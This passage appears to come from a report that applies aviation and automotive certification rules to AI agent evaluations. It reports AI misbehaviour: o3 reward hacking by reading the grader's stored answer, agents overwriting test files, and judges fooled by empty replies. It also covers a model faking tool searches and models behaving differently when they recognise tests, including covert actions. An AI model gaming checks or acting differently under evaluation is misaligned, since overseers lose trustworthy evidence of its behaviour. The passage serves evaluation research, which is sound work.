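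DO-330 requires a step it calls validation, but this only confirms that the tool meets the needs of the software project. Similarly, a qualified code generator only gives confidence that the code contains what the model contains, and Pothon warns against using it to verify the model.

DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so Holloway and Graydon think it would not, on its own, serve communities in which software developers write their own requirements. AI evaluations are often built in this way. The same team may invent the task, build the mock services and write the marking rules, so a harness can meet its specification and still reproduce the team's mistaken idea of a server administrator's job. Evidence that the tasks resemble real work therefore has to come from outside the harness.

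### Classifying the harness and the grader

Classifying the parts of an AI evaluation under these standards is only an analogy. Suppose the backup agent will be able to move money, and its developer decides to treat it like Level A or B software.

Criterion 3 applies to the harness, which doesn't become part of the agent but could hide a fault. If the harness fails to record some of the agent's requests, any misuse in them will be missing from the evidence. Under ISO 26262, reading the transcripts does little to lower the harness's level, because the harness writes the transcripts and a reader can't see what it left out. A separate record, such as a log of network traffic kept outside the sandbox, would help much more.

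The grader's classification depends on what the developer does with its verdicts.

| Tool and use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, with no separate record of the agent's actions | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3 |
| Grader, with people rechecking every verdict | No qualification needed | TCL1 |
| Grader, with nobody rechecking its verdicts | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3 |
| Grader whose pass justifies dropping a different check | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TCL3 |
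| Grader whose scores the developer uses to train the agent | Criterion 1, TQL-1 or TQL-2 | TCL3, unless later tests would expose the fault |

The last row covers a common arrangement, reinforcement learning, in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters so that it earns higher scores. If the scores come from a grader that passes runs with a missing log, training may teach the agent to make the log disappear. The grader can therefore introduce an error into the agent much as a code generator can introduce one into flight software, although the grader's output, unlike generated code, doesn't become part of the finished product.

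### When a pass replaces another check

Suppose the developer's plan has the grader search the payment log for the password and an engineer read every transcript to see whether the agent looked for other credentials or passed any on. As long as the plan keeps both checks, the grader's result is used only to check the payment log, so TQL-5 is enough.

After 300 passes, the developer decides that the engineer no longer needs to read the transcripts. The grader's code hasn't changed, but its pass now replaces the engineer's check of behaviour that the grader doesn't examine. For example, it would pass an agent that copied the password into a message to its colleague. Criterion 2 now applies, and the grader needs TQL-4.

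TQL-4 is realistic for a short program that searches a log, because somebody could describe everything the program does and test all of it in a few days. It's hard to see how anyone could do that for a grader that is a large AI model, because nobody can write a complete description of what a language model does. The marking instructions do describe what the user wants from the model, which may be enough for TQL-5. If the provider updates the model during the project, the developer would have to repeat at least some of the evaluation of the grader.

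According to Pothon, applicants who can't meet TQL-4 may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what it checks directly. The developer could then use the AI grader to answer the question in its marking instructions, but the engineer would still have to read transcripts.

DO-330 also lets applicants use a tool's service history to raise its level. If a second check runs beside the tool for a long time and never finds an error, the applicant may propose dropping the check. Such a history would be weak evidence for the password grader unless the agent had misbehaved. Ten thousand transcripts of good conduct show that the grader seldom raises false alarms, but not that it would notice a misuse. The relevant evidence is the number of real misuses the grader has caught, which may be close to zero for a well-behaved agent.

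Reading a sample of transcripts is a common compromise. Suppose the agent used the password in 5 of the 300 runs and the grader missed all 5. An engineer who reads 30 randomly chosen transcripts has a 59 percent chance of seeing none of those runs. Sampling is good at exposing frequent grader errors, but it doesn't justify high confidence in detecting rare ones, so it would not bring the grader down to TCL1.

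Another option is to have a qualified tool check the output of an unqualified one. A simple log search could check an AI grader's verdicts. Pothon lists the conditions: the qualified tool must cover everything that needs checking, users must configure it correctly, a single error must not be able to affect both tools, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. The log search and the AI grader would fail the third condition if both relied on the same faulty log from the harness.

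### Putting the grader's error rate into the result

Evaluators can measure how often a grader misses a failure and include this in their calculation. Let p be the chance that the agent misuses the password in a run, and s the chance that the grader notices when it does. If the grader raises no false alarms, it flags a run with probability sp. The chance of no flags in n runs is therefore (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the 95 percent limit becomes

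p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If a perfect grader finds no misuse in 300 runs, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 1 percent. If the grader detects half of misuses, the limit is 2 percent. A grader that cannot detect misuse provides no limit, however many runs it passes.

To estimate s, evaluators need transcripts in which the agent did misuse the password. They could write 60 themselves or generate them by instructing a model to misbehave. If the grader flags all 60, its miss rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the same 3/n rule. The limit on misuse then rises only slightly, to about 1.05 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence in the combined result. This estimate is weak if the transcripts are too similar. If they all show the agent pasting the password into an ordinary payment request, they provide no evidence about whether the grader would catch misuse that takes an unusual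 route.

### Errors that evaluators have found

Published audits show that graders and harnesses go wrong often enough to change results, and some of the simplest errors inflate the model's score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined widely used tests of AI agents, including τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. In some of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

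Zhu and colleagues also found an isolation flaw in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. The agent could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. This was a fault in the harness, and correct marking rules could not have made up for it.

Some models find such openings by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one run, the model had to make a program faster, but it searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned that. Any exploit that went undetected would have inflated the model's score. The rate was below 1 percent on METR's broader set of software tasks. METR suggested this might be because the model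 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

Ordinary tool qualification doesn't cover systems that look for weaknesses in their test equipment, because something like an aircraft's bank limiter doesn't do that. The closest rule in DO-330 keeps an unqualified tool from interfering with a qualified one. Applied to agents, it would mean running the grader where the agent can't read or change it, and testing that the separation holds.

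AI judges also make errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues asked language models to decide whether an answer matched a reference solution. The judges often accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to rate their own writing above that of others, even when people judged the two equally good. Both errors raise the score of the model under test, the second when that model is also the judge. Newer judges may do better on these tests, but when a developer uses one model as both agent and judge, the same flaw can still affect both the agent's work and its evaluation.

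Errors can also make a model seem worse than it is. An understated score is dangerous when the claim is that a model is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, though it errs on the side of caution when the claim is that an agent works well. Zhu and colleagues found an error of this sort in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Some websites had changed since the benchmark's designers wrote the checks, so correct actions were marked as failures, and the benchmark underestimated performance by 28 percent.

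OpenAI found a larger problem in 2026, when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems long used to compare models. It examined 138 problems that its models often failed to solve. At least 59 percent of these had flaws, such as tests that rejected working solutions for not using a function name the problem never mentioned. Because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of all 500. These flaws made the models seem less capable than they were. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, which inflated their scores.

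Careful grading can still produce a wrong score if the answer key has errors. Suppose a model does 50 physics calculations, and the human solution to one of them is wrong. If the model solves that problem correctly, the grader will mark its answer wrong, and the model's score will be two percentage points too low.

OpenAI's audit looked at problems that its models tended to fail. Rechecking failures can show that a grader is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. The backup agent has 300 passes and no failures, so finding the grader's mistakes would require rechecking passes.

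## Showing that the simulated world matches the real one

Simulation results are of little use unless the simulated world resembles the real one, even if the harness records every action and the grader judges every run correctly. The most detailed legal rules on how to show this resemblance are in Part 4 of Annex III to the European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles. They cover the whole virtual toolchain, meaning all the simulation programs that a manufacturer combines to test a driving system. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left these rules unchanged. The manufacturer collects its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses.

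### Records, people and data

Part 4 begins with requirements for managing the toolchain. The manufacturer must keep every version that produced certification data, describe what changed between releases, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If engineers correct the wet-road model in version 9, the manufacturer must be able to tell which of the million simulated crossings ran on version 8.

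The manufacturer must also explain why it trusts the people who validate the toolchain and those who later use it to test the driving system. In their guidance on the regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues recommend training that covers the simulation's limits and how to recognise unrealistic results. The authority can check whether the manufacturer follows ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, or something similar, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the team's expertise with its own.

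The rules on data pedigree require a record of where the validation data came from, how good they are, and whether they cover the functions the manufacturer wants to simulate. A model can't be more accurate than the measurements behind it. If the speed sensor on the test track is off by 1 km/h, a simulator that matches the track data perfectly will have the same error.

The manufacturer must know how much the results of any simulation that uses randomness vary from run to run, and must be able to repeat a run exactly. This is harder with AI agents. A harness can rebuild the same container each time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and evaluators who use the model over the internet may not control the hardware or the random numbers. They often can't reproduce a failure, so the original transcript may be the only evidence of it.

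### Assumptions, code and sensitivity

Next, the manufacturer states the simulation's assumptions, explains how they limit its use, and lists the sources of uncertainty. It also has to justify the gap it will tolerate between simulated and real results, given the purpose of the test. A one-metre error in stopping distance could decide whether a simulated car hits a pedestrian, but it hardly matters in a test of whether the car reads a speed limit sign. The regulation gives no figures for a tolerable gap, and Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of toolchain.

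A criticality assessment, based on scales like those of ISO 26262 and NASA, then determines which models and tools need a full credibility assessment.

Before comparing the simulation with the road, the manufacturer has to verify it by looking for errors in the code, estimating the numerical errors in the calculations, and trying enough combinations of inputs to find any that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. In one technique that Ciuffo and colleagues list, engineers invent a solution, derive the equations that would produce it, and check that the program recovers it. The solution doesn't have to make physical sense, because the check concerns only the program's arithmetic.

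Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs need the most care. In the formula for stopping distance, v²/(2a), a 1 percent error in the speed changes the result by about 2 percent, and the same error in the deceleration changes it by about 1 percent. But if the engineers know the speed to within 2 percent and the deceleration only to within 5 percent, they might worry more about the deceleration, because it could shift the distance by about 5 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the speed.

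An agent's evaluators could do a similar analysis by rewording the colleague's messages, moving the exposed password to another file or making the payment service slower. If the misuse rate jumps when they reword one sentence, they need to find out how real colleagues write.

### A braking test with numbers

The simulator described earlier halved the car's grip in the rain, but the real road left only two-fifths of it. The engineers could calibrate the simulator, which means adjusting its numbers to fit real data. They would brake the real car from 30 km/h several times on a wet track, then lower the simulated grip until the simulated car slowed at the same steady rate, 2.8 m/s². The corrected simulator would then predict a stopping distance of 34.4 metres from 50 km/h.

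Showing that it matches the stops from 30 km/h would prove very little, because the engineers adjusted it until it did. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any small set of runs and still be wrong about the next one. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore advise validating a simulator on different scenarios from those used to calibrate it. In this case, the engineers brake from 50 km/h and record the deceleration every tenth of a second. The first half-second looks like this:

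| Time (s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car (m/s²) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Simulated car (m/s²) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The simplest measure in the guidance is the relative peak error, which compares the highest values of the two signals:

|real peak − simulated peak| / real peak = |3.0 − 2.8| / 3.0 ≈ 7 percent

A 7 percent error may look acceptable, but the peak doesn't show that the real brakes take a moment to build up force while the simulated ones work at full strength immediately. The root mean square error (RMSE) uses every measurement. Engineers square each difference, average the squares and take the square root:

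RMSE = √[(1.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0² + 0²) / 5] ≈ 0.66 m/s²

That is almost a quarter of the steady deceleration. The delay adds about 0.8 metres to a stop from 50 km/h but only half a metre to one from 30 km/h, so the slower runs would have understated its effect. The result also depends on how much of the stop the engineers include. If the curves agree for the rest of the five-second stop, the RMSE over the whole stop is only 0.21 m/s². The manufacturer should therefore choose the measure, the time window and the threshold before seeing the data.

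Engineers can also hide a fault when they line up the two recordings. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, a common method is to start both when the signal first reaches a set value. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, this alignment removes the delay from the comparison, even though a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time.

Correlation, another of the suggested measures, can miss a more obvious error because it only shows whether two signals rise and fall together. If a simulated car braked exactly twice as hard as the real one at every moment, the correlation would still be 1, and a value near 1 is supposed to indicate good agreement.

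### Repeated runs

A single stop could be unusual, so the engineers repeat the test ten times. The real car stops in 35.2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 metre. The simulator gives 34.4 metres every time. The guidance suggests a t-test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance variation would explain:

t = (real average − simulated value) × √N / s = (35.2 − 34.4) × √10 / 1.0 ≈ 2.5

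Here N is the number of stops and s is their standard deviation. For ten stops, the usual 5 percent threshold is 2.26, so the engineers reject the assumption that the simulator's average is right.

If the engineers had made only five stops, with the same average and spread, t would have been 1.8 and the threshold 2.78. The simulator would have passed because they had done less testing. With 100 stops, the test would reject a simulator that was wrong by only 30 centimetres, which might not matter. A t-test is therefore a poor way to decide whether a simulator is accurate enough.

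It is more useful to estimate how large the error could be. The ten stops put the average error between 0.1 and 1.5 metres, with 95 percent confidence, while five stops would have put it between −0.4 and 2.0 metres. A manufacturer that has set a tolerance in advance can require the whole range to lie within it. More testing then makes an accurate simulator easier to approve.

A simulation can also match the real average but miss the worst cases. A real car that stops in 34 metres nine times and in 44 metres once has an average of 35 metres, the same as a simulated car that always stops in 35. Ciuffo and colleagues mention the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, but it still needs many runs to detect a rare long stop.

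### From uncertainty to a safety margin

The regulation requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, calibrated parameters and structure, and to calculate how uncertain the results therefore are. The manufacturer must then add a safety margin that reflects this total uncertainty.

For a stop from 50 km/h, 5 percent less grip would add 1.8 metres to the stopping distance, and a speed 1 km/h higher than recorded would add 1.4. The brake delay missing from the simulator could add up to 1.5 metres, and variation between individual stops adds another 2.0 at two standard deviations. The total is 6.7 metres, so the manufacturer would pass a simulated run only if the car stopped at least that far from the pedestrian. Adding the four errors together is cautious, since they are unlikely to all reach their limits at once. A margin of exactly 6.7 metres would give a confidence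 ratio of 1, in the helicopter guidelines' terms.

The manufacturer is also supposed to separate uncertainty it can reduce from uncertainty it can't. More track runs would narrow the estimates of the average grip and the brake delay, but individual stops would still vary.

An agent either uses a password or doesn't, so it is unclear what the equivalent margin would be. One option is to apply a margin to the rate of misuse. If earlier agents misused access up to three times as often in real use as in the sandbox, the developer could multiply the sandbox limit of 1 percent by three. Estimating that factor would require records of real misuse, and few developers will have enough of them.

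### What the manufacturer may do with a validated simulator

For the braking model, the assessment might produce an envelope that covers speeds from 30 to 50 km/h on wet asphalt with one type of tyre. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that a system designed only for towns doesn't need validation at motorway speeds. The envelope is based on the domain of validation, and any extrapolation is stated and justified, as in the helicopter guidelines.

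A more ambitious clause in the regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform in the same way in scenarios outside the validation scope. No finite set of comparisons can guarantee that, so the clause makes most sense as requiring a physical reason to expect the simulation to keep matching the real world in those scenarios.

To find the source of a disagreement, engineers can validate the toolchain in stages. They first drive the simulated car along the real car's path and compare the sensor data. They then compare the objects that the driving software detects in each case. For example, they might measure how well the two boxes that the software draws around a pedestrian overlap, by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the result is 0.6.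 Finally, they let the software drive.

These stages matter because a difference in the sensor data too small for an engineer to notice can change what the software does. Likewise, invented server logs in an agent's sandbox may look authentic to an administrator but still lead the agent to behave differently than it would with real ones.

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, measures and thresholds, so the strongest check is one it can't prepare for. The authority may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. For example, if the manufacturer claims that the envelope includes worn tyres, the authority could ask for a prediction of the stopping distance from 45 km/h on them, then measure the real distance. But Part 4 doesn't require these tests, and an authority that relies on the handbook alone is mostly checking whether the manufacturer has been thorough.

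Ciuffo and colleagues also reproduce a NASA scale that rates validation from 0 to 4. The last column below applies the scale to the agent that repairs backups.

| Level | Which results agree | Compared with what | For the backup agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No or insufficient evidence | No or insufficient evidence | Nobody has compared the sandbox with a workplace |
| 1 | The concept fits the problem | Some source of comparison exists | An administrator agrees that the task resembles the job |
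| 2 | Most key results | A sufficiently similar system | Most key behaviours match those of an earlier agent at work |
| 3 | All key results | The real system in a representative environment | All key behaviours match this agent's in a trial at a typical company |
| 4 | All results | The real system across its full range of use | Everything matches across all the jobs customers give it |

A supervised trial could bring the sandbox to level 3 for common behaviours, such as how often the agent opens configuration files or asks a colleague for help. Misuse of a password may be too rare to compare directly, so the developer would have to measure things that happen on every run, as with the 100 landings in aviation, and argue that they are relevant to the misuse.

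Another scheme in the guidance scores six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, average and highest scores. The lowest score is the one to look at first, because a toolchain with five scores of 3 and a 0 for validation still averages 2.5, even though nobody has shown that it matches real driving conditions.

### UN Regulation 185 and its companion

The global rules that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026 consist of two texts with the same technical requirements, issued under different international agreements. A UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A global technical regulation, under a 1998 agreement, also suits countries such as the United States that have a different approval system. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from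 the US road safety agency, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting such a regulation into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

The global technical regulation, now GTR No. 26, came first. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US, established it by consensus on 24 June, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining.

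UN Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object by the end of January 2027. In June, UN News had expected a wait of about a month.

The global regulation requires test tools to be credible, and late amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs also require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Under the same amendments, certain rules for track tests apply when an assessor conducts or requires such tests, which suggests that the global regulation, unlike the EU one, doesn't always require a track test.

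An assessor's own confirmatory tests may be virtual. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, though they may explore conditions at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the tests can expose a fault in the driving system but will probably miss a simulator fault that also affected the manufacturer's earlier runs. The forum may adopt the final guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

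In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London, who works for the simulation software company rFpro, welcomes the draft rules because they make simulation an essential part of the safety case. Manufacturers still have to test in the real world. The UK and the European Commission have proposed building on Regulation 185 to let virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a workshop on the proposal had not yet settled the levels of credibility or how to treat uncertainties and safety margins.

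ISO is preparing a standard with criteria and procedures for assessing virtual test environments as a whole. It won't cover the validation of individual sensor or vehicle models.

### What an agent's sandbox leaves out

EASA's draft memorandum on avionics asked applicants to list the differences between the test environment and the real one. For the backup agent, the list could begin like this:

- **Tools.** The sandbox contains a few services that the evaluators built or copied. A real company may have hundreds, including old ones that nobody fully understands, and some will return errors that the evaluators never thought of.
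- **Users.** The simulated colleague answers promptly, stays on the subject and knows what the evaluators wrote into the script. Real colleagues forget details, change their minds or go on holiday.
- **Defenders.** Nobody in the sandbox is watching for suspicious activity. A real security team might block the agent's account after its first odd request.
- **Length of work.** The test ends when the backup works, usually within hours. An agent in service may keep going for weeks, while old instructions, permissions and mistakes accumulate.
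- **Consequences.** No money moves and no customer loses data, so the evaluators never see the damage or how the agent reacts to it. A model may also notice that nothing is at stake.

These simplifications distort the result in different directions. Leaving out defenders makes an agent that attacks computer networks look more dangerous than it would be against a guarded company. A short test can make an agent look safer than it is if problems appear only after weeks of work. The evaluators therefore need to say which way each simplification is likely to push the score, and why.

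### When working code is not usable code

Software development offers some of the best comparisons between test scores and real work, because a program's maintainers can judge the same code that an automatic test has passed. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38 percent of the attempts. None of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, even when the code did its main job correctly. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a solution that had passed would take another 20 to 30 minutes to finish, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

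The sample was small and the model is now old, but METR found a similar gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another. In the study, they approved only about two-thirds of the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents also couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. The study therefore shows that passing the tests is a poor measure of whether code is ready to use, but the models may still have been able to write acceptable code.

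This resembles the relative peak error in the braking example. An automatic test measures one feature of the work accurately, and a developer can make it stricter without measuring the others. A safety claim depends on whether any of the unmeasured features are harmful. For example, a grader that checks only whether the backup works would pass an agent that had repaired it by giving every employee access to the database.

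### Replaying real conversations

Developers can build tests from records of real use instead of inventing users and tasks. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the final answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They then searched the new answers for misbehaviour.

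In real conversations, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI traced this to a training error that rewarded superficial use of the tool. Few evaluators would have thought to write a test for this behavior, so real conversations can help uncover the kind of unknown scenarios covered by ISO 21448.

The replays also give a predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour, which the developer can compare with the observed rate after release. Suppose the replays predict 10 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real traffic contains 15. The prediction was too low by a factor of 1.5, and the developer can allow for an error of that size next time. By repeating this comparison for many behaviours and several models, the developer builds a validation record like the one the EU regulation requires for a driving simulator.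 The developer should use the same grader on both sets, or the comparison will mix grader errors with replay errors.

Replays work best for behaviours that are fairly common. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. New products have no past traffic to replay. And if the new model's users ask for different things, old conversations will no longer represent them.

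Replacing one answer in a recorded conversation is open-loop testing, because the user's earlier messages can't change and nobody replies to the new answer. If the backup agent runs a different command from the one in the record, the evaluators need a simulated server to produce the output, and they must validate that server like any other part of the sandbox.

### Simulated users and real ones

Tests of customer-service agents usually have a second language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using shopping tasks from τ-bench. Changing which model played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately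 difficult ones. They were also poorer substitutes for some groups, especially speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

The error depends on the task and on who the customers are, so a developer can't correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In the EU regulation's terms, the simulated customer needs its own envelope.

Zhou and colleagues ran the complete τ-bench procedure with 451 people and compared them with 31 models acting as customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The models were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they seldom showed realistic frustration or gave vague instructions. As a result, agents tended to succeed more often with the models than with people.

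Both studies measure task completion, which is only indirectly related to safety. Still, the backup test could easily miss a problem if the simulated colleague is cooperative. A tired manager might write "just get it working, I don't care how", and the agent might take this as permission to use the exposed password. If the simulated colleague never writes such a message, 300 clean runs can't show how the agent would respond to one.

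### Cyber ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes two of them. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. An agent has to combine many skills over a long sequence of steps, which makes the ranges much more realistic than separate puzzles.

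At the time of that study, the best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The institute noted that the range had no active defenders, lacked security tools that are common in real networks, and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

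The result supports the narrower claim that the model could take over a small network with weak defences once it had access. To support a broader claim, the institute could add defenders one at a time and measure how much each changes the outcome, as the driving engineers vary the grip or the speed. It would still need to show that its simulated defenders respond as quickly and make as many mistakes as real security teams.

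## Systems that behave differently when they recognise a test

Anyone who validates a simulator assumes that the system under test responds to its inputs and not to being tested. That assumption is safe for brakes, so a car that needs 34.4 metres to stop on a wet track should need about the same on a wet street. But if a system can detect signs of a test and act on them, its results only describe how it behaves in tests, and a more realistic simulator helps only if it removes those signs.

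### Volkswagen's diesel cars

For decades, regulators measured a car's exhaust only in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 20 or 30 minutes. The fixed pattern makes results comparable between laboratories but also makes the test easy to recognise.

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. According to the agency's notice of violation, the engine computer used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to work out whether the car was being tested. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to settings that weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs,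 rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal level. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the engine software compared the distance the car had covered over time with the profiles of known test cycles. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so hills and traffic alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. Volkswagen recalled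 cars for a software update, but Californian regulators still measured high emissions. In September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted what the software did.

A thousand more laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. The road tests worked because they measured exhaust emissions during normal driving, and the researchers didn't need to know anything about the software.

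The European Union was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal, because diesel cars had for years emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass both a laboratory test and a road test. The road test takes 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway driving, with real traffic and weather instead of a fixed pattern of speeds. Road results may exceed the laboratory limit by a set margin. For diesel cars, the limit is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The EU at first multiplied it by 2.1 for road tests, which allowed 168 milligrams and gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The multiplier fell to 1.43 from 2020 and to 1.10, or 88 milligrams, for types approved from September 2023. The remaining allowance covers measurement uncertainty in the portable equipment.

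Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of AI tests and its developer rewards it for doing well in artificial tasks.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some of them tests and some records of real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared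 with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models and people both did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

These models are now old, and the study shows only that they could recognise a test when asked. During a task, a model may never assess whether it is being tested, or may do so without changing its behaviour.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that its user needed. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers then edited the reasoning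 to add or remove this suspicion and let the model continue. Covert actions became less common when the suspicion was added and more common when it was removed. Some of the improvement after training may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Anthropic has tried to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested by altering its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing. Researchers record the activations on prompts that describe a test, subtract those on similar prompts that don't, and treat the difference as a direction that represents awareness of testing. They then weaken the activations in that direction while the model works. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had voiced suspicion in about 13 percent of its automated audits (tests in which another AI model plays the user and sets up tempting situations). The company wrote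 in the 2025 system card, the document published with a new model, that misbehaviour rose in some tests when researchers suppressed this awareness.

The effect was uneven in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports in the system card that when it suppressed an earlier version's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it and to help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and attempts to preserve itself changed little. This gives some reassurance about those last three behaviours, but the direction the researchers weakened may represent only part of the model's awareness, or may affect other things as well.

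### Awareness in the latest models

System cards now regularly report awareness of being tested, but the figures are hard to compare. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and found signs of awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in audits. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In most of the 7.6 percent, the model did not mention a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29 percent for the same model, but that is a share of transcripts, and one turn with signs of awareness may be enough to count a transcript of many turns.

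In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). The equivalent figures were 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, reports more signs of awareness than in its predecessor, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

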